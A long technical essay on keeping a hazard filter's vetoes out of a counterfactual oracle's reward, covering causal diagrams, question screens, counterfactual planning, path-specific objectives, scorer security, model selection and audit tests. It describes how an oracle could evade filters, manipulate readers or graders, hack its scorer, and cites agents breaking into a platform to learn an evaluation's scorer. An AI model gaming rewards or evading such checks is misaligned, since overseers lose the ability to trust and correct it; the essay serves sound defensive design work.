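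3. Draw an arrow from O to F, because readers react to the answer. Draw arrows from O and F_E to R, because the scorer compares the answer with the erased outcome.
4. Add a circle V for the veto. Give it an arrow from everything the filter inspects and an arrow to everything the verdict can change, including what people hear about it.
5. Follow the arrows forward from O through V. If they lead to R, the oracle may have an incentive to control the veto.

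Applied to the arrangements from the payoff analysis, the check gives these results:

| Arrangement | Arrows out of the veto | Path from answer through veto to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reading-path filter | V → F | none |
| Unscored veto | V → F, V → R | O → V → R |
| Scored veto | V → F, V → R | O → V → R, and O → V → F → R |
| Penalised veto | V → F, V → R | O → V → R |
| Reading-path reward, but the filter also runs on erased answers and publishes its verdicts | V → F, V → F_E | O → V → F_E → R |

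The scored veto adds an arrow from F to R, which creates a second path. It grades vetoed answers against the ordinary world, where people may have heard about the veto. The reward formula in the last row doesn't include the veto, so a reviewer who read only the formula would miss the problem.

The diagram rests on a definition that a reviewer can also apply with numbers. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) restate it in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. An agent acting optimally has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if the expected reward would change when that variable took the value it would have had under some other action, while the agent's own action stayed the same.

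In the laboratory example, an oracle that expects a yield of 40, with a variance of 4 and c = 10, does best by answering 40 under all four arrangements, and the filter passes that answer. If the answer stays at 40 but the veto is set to what it would have been for an answer of 50, the expected reward changes from 0.06 to 0 under an unscored veto, 6 under a scored veto, and −0.94 under a penalised veto with λ = 1. It stays at 0.06 with a reading-path filter. The first three arrangements therefore give this oracle an incentive to influence the veto, even though it answers honestly and its behaviour on this question would not reveal the incentive.

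The check finds only paths through arrows that are in the diagram, so it misses any path that depends on an omitted arrow. It also assumes an agent that already maximises its reward, so it can miss a training process that skips vetoed episodes and drifts as a result. To catch that, the reviewer should add a circle for "this episode updates the model" and make sure that no arrow reaches it from V. The diagram should also describe the reward used in training, even if the deployed oracle no longer receives any, because, as *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* points out, a system with frozen parameters still acts as if it were pursuing its training reward.

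### Screening the question first

A question screen helps keep refusals uninformative. It also keeps the veto out of the reward, because the veto V depends on the question instead of the answer. If the screen refuses a question, the episode never starts. The screen affects which questions the oracle learns from, but the oracle still does best by answering each accepted question honestly.

Screening questions keeps the veto out of the reward only if the screen uses information that the current answer cannot affect, such as the question, the user's permissions and the public record. A screen that judges a question by the oracle's draft answer is filtering answers. A screen can safely use earlier answers if the oracle is episodic, but an oracle that optimizes for future rewards could use its current answer to influence which questions it receives later.

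The worst gap is still the harmless-looking question with a dangerous answer, such as a request for a future chemistry paper or next year's best forum posts. The danger comes from future events that the user doesn't know about and the screen has no information on.

A question screen can also miss disguised questions. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, a theoretical paper from 2025, proves that a system that filters prompts for a more powerful AI cannot reliably block every harmful one. A question screen therefore can't be the only protection against a determined user, but it is still useful because most users aren't trying to get around it.

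Screening also stops harmless answers. Suppose a laboratory asks every week about the yield of its risky procedure, and the honest forecast is above 48 in three weeks out of ten. An answer filter withholds those three forecasts. Because the question is the same every week, a screen has to block all ten forecasts or none, so it either loses seven harmless forecasts or releases three hazardous ones.

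A builder should therefore use a question screen to block topics on which almost any informative answer would be dangerous, and a reading-path filter to inspect the answers to all other questions.

### Choosing from a list checked in advance

Designers can also inspect the answers before the oracle runs, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle. They can build its list L of allowed answers by, for example, estimating the length K of the shortest message that could do harm and allowing only shorter ones. Every answer on the list has already passed, so the oracle can't trigger or evade a filter by choosing between them.

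This oracle doesn't need erasures. If every available answer is safe to read, people can read the answer, act on it and score it in the same episode. The oracle then learns from every question instead of one in a hundred, and users never lose an answer to a random erasure.

People can also ask questions that no automatic scorer could grade. For example, to find the most promising research project on a list, a funder could fund the oracle's choice and another project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective.

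The price is that the answer can again affect the outcome. Suppose an investor asks which of 50 companies' shares will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the final rank of the one that the oracle named. The best performer earns 1, the second best about 0.98 and the worst 0. If the investor is too small to move prices, the oracle does best by naming the company it thinks will win. If thousands of investors buy whatever it names, several companies could win simply by being named, and the reward gives the oracle no reason to prefer the one with the best prospects.

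The list therefore suits questions that Armstrong and O'Rourke call top answer preserving. On such a question, the answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent also scores best when people see the oracle's choice. For other questions, designers can keep the list and bring back erasure, scoring only the choices that nobody reads.

A list of permitted answers designed to prevent escape needs more checking before it can keep the oracle from releasing hazardous information. A message's length is a reasonable guide to whether it could persuade someone to free the oracle, but even a short answer can be hazardous, such as "yes" to "Will this compound work as a nerve agent?" Designers therefore have to check each answer together with its question. They also have to limit series of questions, since 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one item out of about a million.

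The list of allowed answers must also include a true one for every possible yield. An answer box that stops at 48 has no true answer if the yield is higher. Three bands, "20 or less", "above 20 and up to 40" and "above 40", cover every possible yield. If the oracle earns 1 for naming the right band and 0 otherwise, and its answer doesn't affect the yield, it does best by naming the band it considers most likely. An oracle that expects 50 can truthfully answer "above 40" without revealing that the yield will probably exceed 48. This may be the best design for a user who only needs to know roughly how the procedure will perform.

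### Erasing answers only inside the planning model

The oracle in Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* combines its planning world, in which people always see a blank screen, with a learning world that describes the real situation, including people who read the oracle's answers. For each candidate answer a, the oracle predicts the outcome in the planning world and calculates how well a would describe it. It then displays the best candidate on the real screen:

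o = the answer a that maximises 𝔼(S(F, a) | blank screen)

The blank screen is the same for every candidate, so the answer cannot affect the F against which the oracle evaluates it.

The hazard filter stands between the chosen answer and the real screen. It plays no part in the planning world, where the screen is blank whatever the oracle chooses. On the diagram, the path from the answer through the veto leads only to the real world. The oracle learns how the world behaves from a record of events, not from scores. The real outcome enters that record whether or not the filter stopped the forecast, so vetoes leave no gap in it.

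The machine learning is the weak point, because the system has to predict what people do when they see a blank screen, and if the oracle always answers, its record contains no examples. Holtman interprets the random erasures in the original design as a form of exploration that supplies the missing examples. He also suggests a way to do without the erasures. Users who read the answer to one question learn nothing about the answers to most others, so the episode can serve as a blank-screen example for those other questions.

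A filter makes the problem harder because it fills the record with blank screens caused by vetoes. In the earlier panic example, if every blank screen in the record came from a veto, the system may learn that blank screens lead to panics and forecast a profit of 8 when the answer its users wanted was 20. The forecast is wrong even though the oracle has no incentive to cause the error. Engineers should record vetoes and blank screens as different events, and they may also want to blank some screens at random. Random blanking brings back the main drawback of the original design, though perhaps less often.

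The design also needs a system that keeps its model of the world separate from the calculation that picks an answer. An ordinary neural network trained to produce forecasts has no planning world that an engineer can edit.

### Objectives that ignore the veto's influence

The remaining approach leaves the connection between veto and reward in the world but removes it from the oracle's objective. In the online discussion of Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, one participant proposed to collect data using random predictions and random decisions about whether anyone reads them. The oracle would then maximise only the natural direct effect of its prediction on its accuracy. That means comparing each prediction with a default, here an empty one, while holding the state of the world at what it would have been under the default. If F_∅ is the outcome after an empty prediction, the direct effect of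 answering o is

𝔼(S(F_∅, o)) − 𝔼(S(F_∅, ∅))

The second term doesn't depend on o, so the oracle does best by reporting 𝔼(F_∅).

In the panic example, a scored veto favoured the forecast that the veto notice caused to come true. Under the direct-effect objective, the oracle compares both forecasts with a world in which no notice went out. Before the same constant is subtracted from each, with a variance of 4 and c = 10, answering 20 is worth 6 and answering 8 is worth 10 − (4 + 12²) = −138.

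The proposal's author thought this made the zero rewards and the shutdown unnecessary. But someone still has to find out what happens after an empty prediction, and the most reliable way is to hide some answers at random and observe the results. The objective therefore replaces the original design's reward rule, but it still needs episodes in which the answer is hidden.

Farquhar and colleagues generalise the idea to any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is hard to write a good reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action. Their path-specific objective credits an agent only with effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate it, they set that part to a "natural" value that the agent's action cannot influence. One reason they give for treating something as delicate is that designers want to keep two roles apart, as when a judge must apply the law and ignore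 the political consequences. A hazard filter fits this description because the oracle's job is to forecast, while the filter decides what people may read.

For an oracle, the designers would replace the verdict on the actual answer with V₀, the verdict on a default answer. The three rewards that depended on the veto become:

- unscored veto: I_E · (1 − V₀) · S
- scored veto: max(I_E, V₀) · S
- penalised veto: I_E · S − λV₀

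If the default is an empty answer that always passes, V₀ is 0 and all three become I_E · S. The software then has to score the erased answers that the filter would have stopped, so the designers have to build a reading-path filter anyway. For the link that runs through their own code, the path-specific objective therefore leads to the same design, but less directly.

Farquhar and colleagues prefer a default from a trusted policy, which for an oracle could be a basic statistical forecast. V₀ then depends on the question but not on the oracle's answer. Under an unscored veto, the oracle would get no feedback on any question where the filter stopped the basic forecast. Under a scored veto, it would always be scored on those questions, which is attractive because feedback on hazardous subjects is scarce. But the oracle's actual answer might pass the filter and reach readers, and scoring an answer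 that people have read brings back the incentive to manipulate them, so the designers would have to hide that answer as well. The result would be ordinary erasure with a higher ε on hazardous questions, which is a good design because the rate still doesn't depend on the answer.

Path-specific objectives are more useful where the veto affects the reward through people, because no change to the reward code can stop investors from reacting to news. But it is difficult to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can generally identify these effects only over a single time step. A single question to an episodic oracle meets that condition, but in a long conversation each answer affects the next question, so the designers would need a simulation or stronger assumptions.

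Removing the incentive to cause an effect also doesn't remove the effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow fonder of whatever they are shown. Over 100 random seeds, all three ways of setting the natural value slowed the drift in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But tastes still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The method protects only what Farquhar and colleagues call stable parts of the world, which unmotivated behaviour seldom harms.

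A program that asks users to type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their work illustrates the difference between preventing accidents and stopping an adversary. The typed confirmation prevents accidents but does nothing against an intruder, while a secret password would stop both. Most hazard filters are probably like the typed confirmation. They catch dangerous text that nobody has tried to disguise, but do worse against text written to get past them. Keeping the veto out of the reward helps such a filter because it then has to catch only the accidental cases, which it handles best. It doesn't help if the filter misses those too.

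### Scientist AI

The predictor and guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe belong to a research programme called Scientist AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a 2025 review, describes the original proposal as a non-agentic alternative to the general-purpose agents that reinforcement learning tends to produce. The hope is that a more capable system will form better theories and predictions instead of pursuing goals.

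In the 2026 work, training never rewards a prediction for its effects after deployment. This rule also covers the choice between saved versions of the model. That choice must depend only on the fixed training data, so a team following the rule couldn't pick the version with the fewest vetoes after deployment. If a prediction's consequences later become known, a future training run may include them as ordinary observations in a larger dataset.

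Scientist AI's dataset also separates facts from claims, which would suit a filter's log. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe counts as evidence that the company made the statement, not that the product is safe. The log would similarly record a veto as "the filter withheld this answer on this date", which is true even when the filter was wrong, and avoids inventing a label for the answer itself.

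Bengio and colleagues support the rule with a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

Here R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others. C_bad is the factor by which training can increase that share. For illustration, if one predictor in a million were dangerous and training raised the share a hundredfold, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, but they haven't measured either in a working system.

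The bound gives another reason to keep vetoes out of training. To do serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger consistently over many queries, so that harmful answers kept getting past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because training contains no signal that favours this pattern. A reward that rose whenever an answer passed the guardrail would add such a signal.

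In Scientist AI, the predictor also serves as the guardrail. A counterfactual oracle is poorly suited to both roles because it is scored only on unread answers, so it never learns what happens when somebody reads one. Its filter has to get that knowledge from another source.

A poor filter leaves the oracle's incentives alone as long as its verdicts stay out of the reward. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* raises a fair challenge to anyone building a filter, but it concerns how well the filter can judge. The paper questions whether the guardrail role makes sense, because if a Scientist AI is capable enough to check a powerful untrusted system, people might as well use the Scientist AI instead.

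### Graders that don't see the reasoning

AI companies face a version of the same problem when they train models to reason. Many models write out their reasoning step by step, in a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can check the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, much as a hazard filter checks an answer. During reinforcement learning, automated graders decide the reward. If the graders also see the chain of thought, the model can get a higher reward by writing reasoning that looks good, which makes the chain of thought less useful for monitoring.

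On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for the evidence a developer should assemble before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. One guideline says that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, and OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration.

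A developer can break this rule without meaning to. OpenAI had a policy against giving graders access to the chain of thought, but accidentally did so in some of the training of recent models, as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, recounts in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor, but the episode is still a warning for anyone building a filtered oracle. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that it now evaluates during training how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour.

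Hiding the reasoning from the grader stops training from shaping it directly, but training still shapes it indirectly because the reasoning affects the final answer, which the grader does see. The guidelines also recommend adjusting graders to penalise models that try to exploit their test environments. That resembles a penalised veto, since a model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by escaping detection. OpenAI is accepting that risk for visible actions while trying to protect the reasoning so that it can be checked for what the grader missed.

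An oracle's designers can't copy the rule directly by hiding the answer from the hazard filter or the scorer, because both need to read it. The designers can instead separate the filter and the scorer in time, as the reading-path filter does.

### Choosing a design

For most builders, the reading-path filter is the place to start, with a question screen in front of it for the most dangerous topics. It needs no new training method, and a reviewer can confirm the separation by reading the code and the data pipeline. A checked list is better where a coarse answer is enough. Counterfactual planning and path-specific objectives are worth the extra work mainly if real erasures are too burdensome or if news of a veto keeps affecting the outcome. Both methods depend on a good estimate of what people do when they hear nothing. Scientist AI is a different kind of system, so a team that already has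 a counterfactual oracle would have to start again.

| Design | How it separates veto and reward | What it assumes | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading-path filter | The filter runs only after the reward is final | Filter verdicts never reach training or erased episodes | Users lose some answers to erasure, and the veto can't teach the oracle anything |
| Question screen | The refusal depends on the question, not the answer | Dangerous questions are recognisable in advance | It misses harmless questions with dangerous answers and refuses some safe ones |
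| Low-bandwidth oracle | Designers check every possible answer beforehand | Each listed answer is safe for the question asked, and some listed answer is true | Answers are coarse and can be self-fulfilling |
| Counterfactual planning | The oracle plans in a world where the screen is always blank | The model predicts reactions to a blank screen correctly | It needs a separate world model, and vetoes can mislead it |
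| Direct-effect or path-specific objective | The objective holds the veto, or its effects, at a default value | Designers can estimate what would have happened under the default | Estimation is hard beyond a single question |
| Scientist AI | Training uses fixed data and ignores the consequences of deployment | Dangerous predictors are rare, and training doesn't favour them | It requires a new kind of system, and its safety bound is unmeasured |

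## Managing the hazards that remain once veto and reward are separate

With a reading-path filter, the oracle earns the most reward by being accurate, even when an accurate answer would help someone do harm. Suppose a user asks for the text of a chemistry paper from next year that contains a nerve agent recipe. In an erased episode, the oracle scores better if it gets the recipe right. The filter can stop people from reading the recipe, but the oracle still writes it, and training makes it better at doing so.

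Training can also leave the recipe in the model. When the paper comes out, the software uses it to correct the oracle, and deleting the stored answer afterwards doesn't reverse the correction. Anyone who copies the model's parameters, or an engineer who queries the model directly while fixing a bug, can then question it without a filter. A company therefore has to guard the model as carefully as the most dangerous answer it could give.

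### Where the dangerous answers go

Suppose users ask 100,000 questions a month and 500 of the answers are hazardous. With an erasure rate of 1% and a filter that misses 2% of hazardous answers, about 5 hazardous answers go to the scorer unread, 10 reach users, and the filter stops the other 485.

The 485 vetoed answers are dangerous to read, but reading them can't distort the oracle's incentives, because its reward for those episodes is already zero. The software can delete them immediately or keep a sample for reviewers who check the filter's decisions. Some of that text may be manipulative, for instance if the oracle has predicted a hostile AI's message, so the reviewers who read it shouldn't be able to change the filter or the training code on their own.

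The 5 erased answers need stricter handling. The software has to keep each one until the outcome is known, which takes a year for next year's paper. If every question took that long, the store would hold about 60 unfiltered hazardous answers at any time. Raising the erasure rate on dangerous subjects to get more feedback on them would fill the store faster.

Nobody may read an erased answer before the scorer has graded it, both because the content may be dangerous and because the reader could change the score. In the laboratory example, with c = 10 and a variance of 4, an honest forecast has an expected score of 6 and a perfect one scores 10. Suppose an employee looks at one erased answer in 1,000 before scoring, and a persuasive enough message would get the employee to record a perfect score. If the answer includes an explanation that the scorer ignores, the oracle can put the message there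 without making its forecast any worse. It gains an average of 0.004 per erased episode, and would still gain something if the employee looked at one answer in a million. If the answer is a single number, the message has to be in that number, and the oracle would move its forecast by at most about 0.06 to send it.

The store should therefore keep only what the scorer grades. Software can safely discard the explanation in every erased episode, because a rule applied to all answers alike doesn't favour any of them. The software can also encrypt the rest with a key that only the scoring program can use, so administrators can back up the store without reading it.

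If staff have to open an erased answer early in an emergency, such as a legal investigation, they should leave that episode out of training. This is harmless as long as their reason for opening it didn't depend on what the oracle wrote. If they opened it because a security scan had flagged the text, excluding the episode makes training depend on the content again, as the nightly deletions described earlier would. Content scanners must not run on the store until scoring and training are finished, so access controls alone have to protect it until then. Afterwards, the software can delete the answer and keep the score. If one erasure covers several questions, deletion has to wait for the last outcome.

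The true outcome may also be hazardous. To grade a predicted paper, the scorer needs a copy of the real one, including any hazardous recipe it contains. A company that isn't willing to store such text should have its question screen refuse the question, so that the oracle never writes an answer.

### How secure the scorer has to be

The designers of a counterfactual oracle have to assume that it can't tamper with the scorer. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai at first treated this as a modest assumption. The scorer only measures the distance between the oracle's output and the correct label, and Wei Dai argued that if only such a simple program receives the output, reward hacking (earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend) can't happen.

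This is the assumption behind Alex Turner's objection that the oracle's output might affect the machine that computes the score. Turner compared making that machine harder to hack to putting an AI in a stronger box, because in both cases the engineers still have to outwit the AI. If the oracle is far more intelligent than they are, they should expect to have missed something.

Wei Dai replied that the oracle would have little to attack. Engineers could put its output in a memory buffer with minimal processing, produce the label independently and then compare the two with a simple formula. The oracle might still find something to exploit, but the risk seemed much smaller than with reinforcement learning, or with labels that people produce after looking at the output.

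Paul Christiano then pointed out that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's parameters, wouldn't optimise for hacking the scorer. An oracle that hacked its way to a perfect score would stop receiving corrections, but so would a model that interfered with its training in any other way. He thought the question was part of the wider problem of what kind of model results from training. Wei Dai explained that a model trying to minimise its actual error and one trying to minimise its recorded error behave identically in every training episode without a hack, so a developer can't tell from their scores which one training has produced.

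Wei Dai later conceded that even a model whose objective is to minimize its actual error might try to break out and change the label. The practical advice still holds. A buffer and a simple formula make an attack harder, but they don't rule out an incentive to attack.

How hard the scorer is to secure depends on the form of the answer. A program that reads a fixed-length number and subtracts it from another has few places for a bug. A forecast in prose needs a grader that can judge meaning. Today that is usually another language model, and the oracle can write sentences aimed at it, so an answer may manipulate the grader even if no person reads it. Designers who want a secure scorer should ask for numbers or choices from a list wherever they can.

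Hudson and Treutlein think training may favour an oracle that simply reports its beliefs over one that maximises its score, because the truthful oracle is simpler. A score-maximising oracle has to work out its beliefs and then calculate which report would score best. The truthful oracle skips the second calculation and, under a proper scoring rule, does just as well in training. If they are right, this is another argument for keeping the veto out of the reward, because once a veto affects the score, an oracle that does the second calculation can score higher than one that reports its beliefs.

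Recent experience with other AI systems is less reassuring. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) observes that reward hacking seems to have become much worse and more sophisticated as developers scaled up reinforcement learning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents seem to have done this mainly to learn how an evaluation's scorer worked. Unlike those agents, an oracle has no tools and can only answer questions, which offers some protection. A company gives up much of that protection if it lets its oracle run code or search the web to improve its forecasts.

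The label needs protecting too. Staff can look at the question to find the correct label, but they should record the label before the scorer opens the answer. Someone else may still control the source they take the label from. Wei Dai describes an oracle that predicts that a hostile AI or government will take over its training signal. The oracle then expects to score best by giving whatever answer the hostile party will reward, and it may give that answer now, to its users' detriment. No change to the scoring program would fix this, because the program would be correctly comparing the answer with a corrupted label. Using several independent sources for each outcome would help against an ordinary forger, though probably not against an opponent powerful enough to control them all.

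### Choosing model versions by veto rate

A company can keep the filter out of every reward and training update and still reintroduce its influence when choosing between models. Suppose the company trains several versions of an oracle, tests them for a month and keeps the one with the fewest vetoes. Each version learned only from I_E · S, but the company's choice depends on the filter.

If twenty versions of the laboratory's oracle have systematic errors with a standard deviation of 1, the version with the lowest forecasts will understate yields by about 1.9 on average. It will tend to have the fewest vetoes, so the company will probably choose it. If developers then make twenty variations of that version and choose the same way again, the error can grow, unless training on erased episodes corrects it first.

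*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a respectable argument for using a safety test in this way. In its example, a developer's training methods produce an aligned AI, one with the goals the developer intended, only 10% of the time. A test passes 90% of the aligned AIs and fails 90% of the misaligned ones. If the developer penalises failure during training, misaligned models probably learn to pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and tries another method at random, the chance rises to 50%, because out of every 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass.

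That calculation works because aligned models are more likely to pass the test. But versions that evade the filter can be more likely than honest ones to have a low veto rate. An honest oracle triggers the filter whenever the true answer is hazardous, so if the laboratory's procedure often yields more than 48%, an honest version will have many vetoes. Suppose that only one version in ten evades the filter, and that 90% of the evading versions but only 10% of the honest ones meet the company's target for vetoes. Of every 100 versions, 9 evading ones and 9 honest ones meet the target, so discarding the rest raises the chance of getting an evading version from 10% to 50%.

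Real developers also search harder than the argument assumes. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* acknowledges that they normally use earlier results to decide what to try next and try to get the best score they can, so they can overfit to the test, although in practice this causes much less trouble than training on it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply, argues that some indirect measures of alignment are better used in training and others held in reserve. The veto rate should be held in reserve, because a sudden fall in it is a useful warning only if nobody has been choosing models to make it fall.

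The company should choose versions by their scores in erased episodes. If a version produces more hazardous answers than the company can handle, it is better to refuse more questions or stop the service than to switch to a version that triggers fewer vetoes, because switching may only hide the problem.

### When selection reaches across episodes

Even choosing between versions of an oracle by score has a risk, because the published answers, about 99% of the total, affect the world in which the scorer later grades the erased ones. If one version's published answers happened to make markets calmer, its erased forecasts would score better over the month. A company that kept the best-scoring version would then be selecting for the calming effect, even though nothing in training rewarded it.

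Commenters on Wei Dai's post disagreed about whether training could do this by itself. One of them, Ofer, had proposed the algorithm mentioned earlier, which scrambles a model's parameters after each failure and so favours models that keep succeeding. Christiano didn't count it as episodic, because it optimises total performance regardless of where episodes end. He added that most current algorithms are known to optimise reward within each episode, at least roughly. Ofer withdrew his argument as it applied to gradient descent, which pushes a model away from anything that makes the current episode worse. He thought it still applied to evolutionary algorithms, which copy successful models and discard the others.

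A company that picks a winner each month is running a slow evolutionary algorithm on top of gradient descent, so Ofer's worry can apply to the company even if Christiano is right about the training code. Evan Hubinger, another commenter, also thought that ordinary training might produce a model that optimizes for later episodes, because such models may be easier to find. Wei Dai doubted this for an oracle trained by supervised learning, since further training should keep reducing how much it optimizes for the future.

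Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested what happens when selection is added to short-sighted learning. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting raised its current reward by half a point but lowered its next reward by a full point. An agent trained to care only about the current reward should always defect, and under ordinary policy-gradient training the agents almost always did. The experimenters then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, the agents often cooperated, giving up current reward for later reward. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made cooperation more common.

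A second test was closer to forecasting. A learner predicted two random quantities, and deliberately mispredicting one made the other easier to predict next time. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this, but those trained with population-based training and a large population often did.

Even without a population to select from, a Q-learning agent that was supposed to ignore the future kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last action, so its cooperation tended to coincide with the higher rewards that its earlier cooperation had produced. An oracle's designers therefore can't assume that a short-sighted reward formula will produce a short-sighted learner.

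Krueger and colleagues also tried context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment in the future benefits another. This remedy brought the unwanted behaviour close to its normal level in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations with very frequent replacement. It didn't work well in their simulation of a news recommendation service. There, population-based training improved accuracy but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The extra change appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, so a weak oracle might pass a trial that a stronger one would fail.

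A company could adapt the remedy by assigning each question to a version at random and comparing all the versions over the same period. All the published answers would then shape the world that every version faces, so a version that made the world more predictable would help its rivals as much as itself. Random assignment does not stop selection by veto rate from favoring versions that evade the filter, because evasion immediately lowers a version's own veto rate.

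Slow outcomes create a related hazard. In the months before an erased forecast's outcome is known, the same model may answer hundreds of other questions. Hudson and Treutlein distinguish an oracle that aims to be accurate when it makes a prediction from one that aims to have been accurate once the outcome is known. The second kind would use a later answer to make an earlier forecast come true. Training can't separate the two if it never includes such an opportunity, so designers should avoid asking questions whose published answers could affect a forecast that is still unresolved.

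### Letting the oracle weigh the hazards itself

These problems all arise because the oracle ignores danger. A designer might prefer an oracle that considers how its answer could be misused and picks the least dangerous answer that is still useful.

Letting the oracle weigh hazards is most attractive when only part of an answer is dangerous. Suppose next year's chemistry paper is mostly about how pesticides break down in soil but also contains a hazardous recipe. A filter that finds the recipe withholds the whole answer. An oracle that weighs hazards could describe the soil results and leave out the recipe, much as OpenAI's chat models give partial answers to dual-use questions. It might also notice a danger that the filter's designers hadn't thought of, and it would reduce the amount of hazardous text produced and stored.

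Such an oracle would choose the answer o that maximises

u(o) − κ · H(o)

where u(o) is the usefulness of the answer, H(o) is the harm to expect if people read it, and κ is the weight that the designers give to harm. To estimate H(o), the oracle has to predict what readers will do with each possible answer. It then chooses its words for their effect on people, which is exactly what a consequence-blind oracle doesn't do.

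The oracle can also reduce H(o) by changing what readers do. Suppose it adds a warning that the laboratory's procedure often causes explosions. Even a false warning reduces the expected harm if it frightens off people who would have copied the procedure. Designers could add a penalty for false statements, but carefully selected facts can steer people too. In Hudson and Treutlein's view, getting an oracle to use its influence for good is the same problem as aligning an AI that isn't an oracle. A team that could solve that problem would have much less need for a counterfactual oracle.

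Training the oracle to avoid harm is also difficult because an answer causes harm only when somebody reads it, so erased episodes provide no examples. If designers reward the oracle for low harm in the episodes where people read the answer, they restore the motive to manipulate that a reward of zero was meant to remove. They could instead use a fixed program to rate how dangerous the text is. The oracle would then not need to reason about readers, but the rating would act as a proportional penalty, which earlier moved an honest forecast of 50 to 49.5.

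An oracle that weighs hazards has far more influence over the reader than the guardrail in the design by Bengio and colleagues, because the oracle can choose any text, while the guardrail can only release or withhold an answer. This difference weakens a possible defense of the idea, which is that something has to take readers into account and the guardrail already does.

Designers can get some of the benefit of partial answers without giving the oracle this influence. After the oracle has shut down and its reward is settled, separate software can make the answer less precise, for example by turning a forecast of 50 into "above 40". The software must do this for every forecast of that yield. If users normally saw exact numbers and got "above 40" only when the filter had flagged the forecast, they would know the forecast was above 48. Removing a recipe from a long text takes more judgement,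 probably from another AI model. That model would have some influence over readers, so its developers shouldn't train it on how readers respond.

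## Testing a system for a link between veto and reward

To find out whether a filter's verdicts affect an oracle's training, a reviewer can look for a route by which the verdicts reach the training process, or for the changes that such a route would cause in the oracle's answers. Looking for the route takes less work and should come first.

### Inspecting the pipeline

The reviewer starts by listing every place that holds the filter's verdicts. The filter's own log does, and the table of published answers, the record of notices sent to users, retry counters, alert emails and dashboards may too. If the software deletes vetoed answers, the missing rows also show which answers the filter stopped.

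For each place on the list, the reviewer then checks whether any of four processes reads it.

1. **Scoring.** The program that calculates rewards should grade every erased answer once the outcome is known. A rule that skips missing files is a warning sign, because a veto may be the reason a file is missing.
2. **Sampling of training data.** A query for "all published answers" leaves out the vetoed ones without mentioning the filter.
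3. **Averaging of rewards.** If the software subtracts an average reward during training, the reviewer checks whether vetoed answers drop out of that average or enter it as zeros.
4. **Model selection.** This covers the choice between versions, the choice of training settings and the decision to stop a run. A dashboard counts as a route if the engineer who makes these choices can see the veto rate on it.

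Mistakes of this kind can go unnoticed for a long time, as one did at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, which affected three models, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

Reading the code can miss a route from the verdict into training, so the reviewer should also test the system by changing the verdicts. Engineers rerun the training software on a stored batch of episodes, with the same random seeds but with every verdict reversed. The rewards, the training examples, the averages and the chosen model version should all stay the same. If any of them changes, the verdict affects training.

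Counting the answers that the filter stops can reveal missing data. The erasure draw doesn't depend on the answer, so the filter should stop about the same share of erased answers as of unerased ones. Once scoring and training are over, the reviewer can run the filter on the graded part of both groups. If it stops 0.5% of the unerased answers, it should stop about 5 of 1,000 erased ones. The chance of it stopping none is about 0.7%, so a count of zero suggests that something has been removing such answers from the erased group.

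### Comparing a connected copy with a recording copy

For the behavioural test, engineers train two copies of the oracle with the same starting parameters, questions, outcomes and erasure draws. The connected copy goes through the company's real pipeline, including any selection between versions. The recording copy goes through the same pipeline, except that the filter writes its verdicts to a log that no training or selection software can open. The engineers then freeze both copies, ask them the same new questions and run the same filter on all the answers.

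The company can train the copies on past erased episodes instead of live users. Nobody read the answers in those episodes, so the stored outcomes are valid labels no matter what either copy answers now. Engineers can replay the questions with new simulated erasures, so that faults that act in unerased episodes can show up too. A replay doesn't include people's reactions to veto notices, so the reviewer must check separately that notices in erased episodes don't depend on the answer.

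If the verdicts cannot affect training, the copies should differ only by chance. The reviewer should compare their forecasts question by question as well as their total veto rates. A fixed reward for vetoes encourages extra vetoes on hard questions and avoidance of vetoes on easy ones, and these effects could cancel out in the total.

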